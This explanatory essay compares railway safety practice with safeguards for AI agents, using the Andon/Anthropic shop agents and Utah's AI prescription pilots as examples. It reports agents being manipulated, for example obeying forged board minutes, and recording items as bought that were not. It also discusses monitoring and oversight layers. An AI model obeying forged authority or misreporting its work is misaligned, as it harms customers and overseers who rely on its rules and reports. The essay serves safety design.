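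Anthropic and Andon told the newspaper that Claudius may have failed because its conversations had grown too long for it to keep track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too generous with customers. It deliberately added no special protection against manipulation in either phase. Logan Graham, who leads its team of internal testers, said the model had fewer safeguards than the models Claude's users get. The trial therefore shows how an agent can fail under pressure but doesn't measure how often a well-protected one would.

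#### Shops and a café in 2026

By June 2026 the office vending machine was doing much better, according to Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he said in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Petersson sells this technology, so the claim needs independent support. In a short test by about 25 journalists at Fortune, another Andon agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper with instructions to treat a banned request as officially approved.

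That is encouraging after the newsroom trial, but the difference could be due to a better model, stronger defences or a less convincing forgery. One refusal is also very little evidence, since by the formula for clean records it is compatible with such forgeries succeeding up to 95% of the time.

Ordinary requests caused more trouble. When dozens arrived at once, the agent lost several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent gets overwhelmed when people ask for many things at the same time.

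Andon has also put agents in charge of larger businesses, with mixed results. According to Andon's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the agent running its Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff warned that they would probably explode. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written.

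Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left about five months after the shop opened, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). New shops often lose money, and there was no comparable shop run by a human. But revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to the same reports.

The shop's results also depend on its staff. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignores requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist.

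## Which railway practices suit AI agents

Staff at the AI-run shops kept many mistakes small by correcting the agent or ignoring it. Railways depend on staff too, but they also have safeguards that work when nobody notices a problem, and some of these would suit agents. Two medical pilot programs in Utah already use versions of them. Nolla Health has used an AI to write first prescriptions for acne since October 2026, and Doctronic uses one to process prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. The state has temporarily relaxed particular rules for each company.

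### Limits the agent can't override

Train protection applies the brakes whatever the driving software does. The counterpart for an agent is ordinary software between the model and its tools that checks each action before it takes effect. It might refuse any refund over $100, or any payment to an account that staff have not approved. A customer may persuade the agent to offer a larger refund, but the checking software would still refuse it because it doesn't read the conversation.

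Nolla says its AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's system has hard stops to prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation.

The best evidence for such limits is that the personal assistants honoured special requests more often when software blocked checkout until they had read their messages. A second AI is a weaker safeguard if it runs on the same model as the first. The shop manager did, and it obeyed forged board minutes.

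The software needs a limit on the daily total as well as on single actions, because an agent can pay out $50,000 in 500 refunds of $100 each. It can enforce only rules that engineers can state exactly, so it can easily compare two sums of money but can't easily tell whether a calendar entry reveals that an employee has resigned. Train protection has the same weakness with pedestrians.

### Stated conditions and when to stop

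When the Dutch test train no longer met the conditions for automatic running, it stopped and a remote driver took over. A company could likewise state which customers, tasks and amounts of money an agent may handle, and have it pass everything else to a person. It could also limit the length of conversations, since length is easy to measure and may have contributed to the newsroom failures.

Nolla's pilot covers adults in Utah who need a skin treatment, but it excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth. The company can verify a patient's age, but the AI has to judge severity from pictures of the face and the patient's answers. If it mistakes severe acne for mild, it may choose the wrong treatment and fail to notice that it should have stopped.

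Doctronic has published some results on how often its AI stops and refers a case to a physician. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious, or about 87 for every 1,000 requests. They also questioned 9% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information, which is about 65 for every 1,000 requests. A second physician usually sided with the AI on these renewals, leaving about 22 that neither physician supported.

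One of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would question. Obstacle detection involves the same trade-off between false stops and misses. But a needless referral takes a few minutes of a physician's time and doesn't block a line, so a medical AI can reasonably stop much more often than a mainline train.

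The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) disputes that renewals are low-risk. A renewal can depend on whether the patient's health has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new side effect has appeared. A stated condition can't protect a patient if the AI lacks the information to check whether it is met.

### Closing the setting

Platform doors made stations easier to automate without improving the train. A company can similarly make an agent's work easier to automate by replacing free text with forms and limiting the agent to a short list of approved websites. An agent that receives only the amount, date and account number from an invoice is much harder to attack than one that reads the whole page. An order form might also have helped the vending agent that lost several orders when dozens arrived at once.

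This works well for routine tasks, but agents are valuable largely because they can handle requests that don't fit a form. If a company closes the setting completely, ordinary software could probably do the job.

#### Separate markets for agents

Some researchers propose giving AI agents their own markets, much as cities built metros on separate track. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "sandbox economy", although it would be a working market rather than a test environment. Agents might trade in their own currency, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. The separation is meant to contain failures that spread faster than people can react, such as the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock market collapse that the paper attributes to automated trading.

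They propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers would monitor transactions as they happened, an automated system could hold suspicious ones, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would let investigators trace what each agent had done. These measures would give the market something like train protection, provided the overseers ran on different models from the trading agents.

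Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its value depends on trade with the outside, and point out that no single company or government controls how closed the market is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues for keeping agent markets apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, but likewise prefers monitored channels to complete isolation. Harm can get out through each of these channels, and the railway record suggests testing them especially hard, since the trouble at Joo Koon came from the links between two signalling systems.

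Critics worry about who would control a closed market. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) acknowledges that a closed platform could screen out fraudulent agents and insure users against mistakes, but warns that a few companies could gain most of the power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms already have almost unlimited discretion to block agents and should restrict them only to prevent concrete harms. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) suggests that the law could forbid platforms to block agents from the screens people use.

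There are practical objections too. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent booking a trip with several legs, which has to deal with airlines, hotels and transport companies across the open internet. Closing a platform also may not keep agents out. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) points out that an agent can use a website as a person does, even if the platform offers no connection for software.

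Separate markets therefore look most promising for work that can stay almost entirely inside them, such as dividing up computing time. Rio Tinto could run trains without drivers largely because it set the rules for everything on its railway. The operator of an agent market would need similar control to make the market safer, but the critics don't want it to have that power. The proposals are still designs, so there is little evidence about how well such a market would contain a failure.

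### Running the agent beside staff

In Stuttgart, obstacle detection equipment recorded what it detected while a driver ran the train. A company can do the same by giving an agent real requests and recording what it would have done, while staff do the work. The agent must have no way to send messages or change records.

This works better for single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, than for long conversations. If the agent would have asked a different question than the employee did, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, and the rest of the conversation is little help in judging how the agent would have performed.

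The first stage of Nolla's pilot is similar, but physicians review the AI's prescription instead of choosing a treatment before they see it. They may approve a prescription they would not have written themselves, so their agreement would be stronger evidence if they chose a treatment first.

### How Utah widens the AI's role

Nolla's pilot gradually reduces the physicians' role. The table is based on the company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

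| Patients | What physicians check | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a referral or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last one. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

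By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%. If the service grew to 10,000 patients, that rate would allow up to about 60 such events. A flaw that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 60% chance of harming none of the first 500. For the first 100 patients, the bound is 3%, and it applies to the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians could stop a dangerous prescription. Tests of a train with a safety driver likewise measure the safety of the train and driver together.

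The agreement target is more informative. Suppose it means at least 95 agreements in 100 cases. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 10% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of passing, while one with a 3% rejection rate would have about a 92% chance. A hundred cases are therefore enough to catch a system that is clearly worse than the target. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

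Even at 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with about 20 of 500 prescriptions. In the middle stage, those patients could start treatment before anyone reviewed their case. This risk is probably acceptable with creams for mild acne, but it would not be for a drug that could do serious harm within a few days.

Sampling is much weaker at finding rare errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is seriously wrong. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Over the nine months or so that remain after the first two stages, the chance of catching at least one such error would be

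1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

Reviewing every reported side effect should catch many of the others. But a patient may not notice that the AI has mistaken another skin disease for acne.

These numbers also apply only to similar patients and treatments. Doctronic left out injectable drugs for safety and hopes to add some once its system has proved safe, but a good record with tablets is weak evidence about injections. The company has been slow to reduce supervision. It planned for physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients and to review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Healthesystems, an American firm. About seven months after the pilot began, it was still in the first phase.

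The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules for such pilots, but not federal rules. She also asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Testing breakdowns and handovers

The collisions in Kuala Lumpur and on Rio Tinto's railway both happened while staff were recovering a disabled train, so operators should test recovery before a new system starts normal service. For an AI agent, that means making its tools fail on purpose in testing.

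Suppose an agent sends a supplier $500 and the connection fails before the agent gets a confirmation. Trying again may pay the supplier twice, but giving up may leave the supplier with nothing. One remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so the bank's software can recognise a repeat. Testers can cut the connection just before and just after the payment, and check that the supplier gets the money exactly once.

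Such tests are worth running because agents in the sandbox studies often failed after a tool error and overlooked their own earlier mistakes. But these studies did not test whether a person could take over a half-finished task. A person taking over needs a list of what the agent has already changed, sent and paid, drawn from the tools' records because the agent's summary may be wrong.

Bainbridge's argument also applies here. At Doctronic's current referral rate of 28%, physicians get plenty of practice. If the company cut referrals to 1%, physicians would see only the strangest cases and might get out of practice with routine ones.

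### Independent investigation

The NTSB's public report on the Washington collision let other metros look for the same fault. Most of what is known about AI agents' failures, as with the AutoHaul collision, comes from the companies involved. Anthropic was unusually open about its shop, but it chose what to test and what to publish.

Utah has some outside checks. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, lets the company share de-identified patient data with auditors the office has vetted. In a public update, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also that outside testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. Doctronic's own physicians judged the AI's decisions in the published results, but the office has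 begun an independent review.

Regulators did not involve every relevant body early enough. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board.

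Investigating an accident is a different job from monitoring a pilot project. An investigator needs the power to obtain records from every company involved, including the model's developer, and to publish findings those companies dislike. Investigators can rerun an agent's case hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which they can't do with a train collision. They need the original model, instructions and data to do this, so companies would have to keep these after an incident.

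### Where the comparison breaks down

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues that human economic institutions reflect human limits and may not suit agents. Railway practices similarly reflect the limits of trains, and agents differ from trains in ways that weaken several of the safeguards.

The most important difference between trains and agents is that stopping is less safe for an agent. A stationary train is usually safe if the signalling protects it, but an agent that stops after cancelling a flight and before booking another leaves its user without a flight. Software can undo all the changes within one company's records if any step fails, but it usually can't do this across an airline, a hotel and a bank. The agent can reduce the danger by booking the new flight before it cancels the old one, but for some tasks no order of steps is safe.

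Agents also face people who want them to fail, so working reliably with ordinary users is weak evidence of how they will handle an attack. A spending limit enforced outside the model restricts the damage even when an attack succeeds, which makes it a more useful safeguard than another thousand routine tests.

A train is also confined to its rails, while an agent chooses its own steps. The smallest set of tools in Microsoft's sandbox has 27 tools, which allows 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences of ten tool calls. Most make no sense, but testers still can't list the sensible ones the way a railway can list its routes.

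Railway equipment lasts for decades, but developers replace AI models every few months, and much of the safety record has to be rebuilt for each new model. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes basing an agent's economic permissions on its weakest result across several robustness tests. Certification would weaken over time, and agents would face random re-tests. Expiry dates make sense for a product that changes so fast. But the scheme protects people only as well as its tests predict behaviour at work, and scores often vary greatly between kinds of work.

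### The case for learning by deployment

Many errors made by AI agents are easy to undo, an advantage that railways lack. This supports the argument for releasing agents early and learning from use. A company can restore a deleted file or reverse a refund, although it can't take back a disclosed secret.

AI agents are also easy to test repeatedly. ShellBench included 53,100 attempts, while the Dutch train completed 49 automatic runs. If each attempt took ten minutes, one agent would need about a year, but 1,000 copies could finish in about nine hours. The copies would all face the same tasks, though, so this testing would find rare failures in known situations but wouldn't reveal unknown situations.

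Real use can reveal such failures, as it did with the shop's onion contract. If the ten million people who set up Meta's assistant each gave it one task a day, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would happen ten times a day. Railways never had evidence on that scale. A developer can also correct every copy of an agent within hours of finding a fault.

Utah has built its AI policy around this argument. In *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, Banta (2026) writes that the state learns about AI while companies test it under supervision. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office recommends changes to state law based on what it learns.

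Delaying the AI's release also does harm, which a regulator would overlook if it counted only the harm from releasing it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. If that share applies to deaths, it comes to 37,500 a year, and preventing 1% of them would save 375 lives. The 125,000 and 30% figures come from the company, and the state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps patients.

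The argument depends on people noticing failures. Most failures in Microsoft's sandbox looked like successes, so millions of users could encounter the same fault without reporting it. To catch such faults, companies would also need to check a sample of completed tasks.

Who bears the risk also matters. Nolla's patients give informed consent, and its agreement with the state bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm. A stranger whose website an agent damages has not agreed to the risk. Learning by deployment is easiest to justify when the people exposed have consented, someone checks the results, and the errors are small enough to correct. An acne cream meets those conditions much better than an agent with access to a company's bank account.
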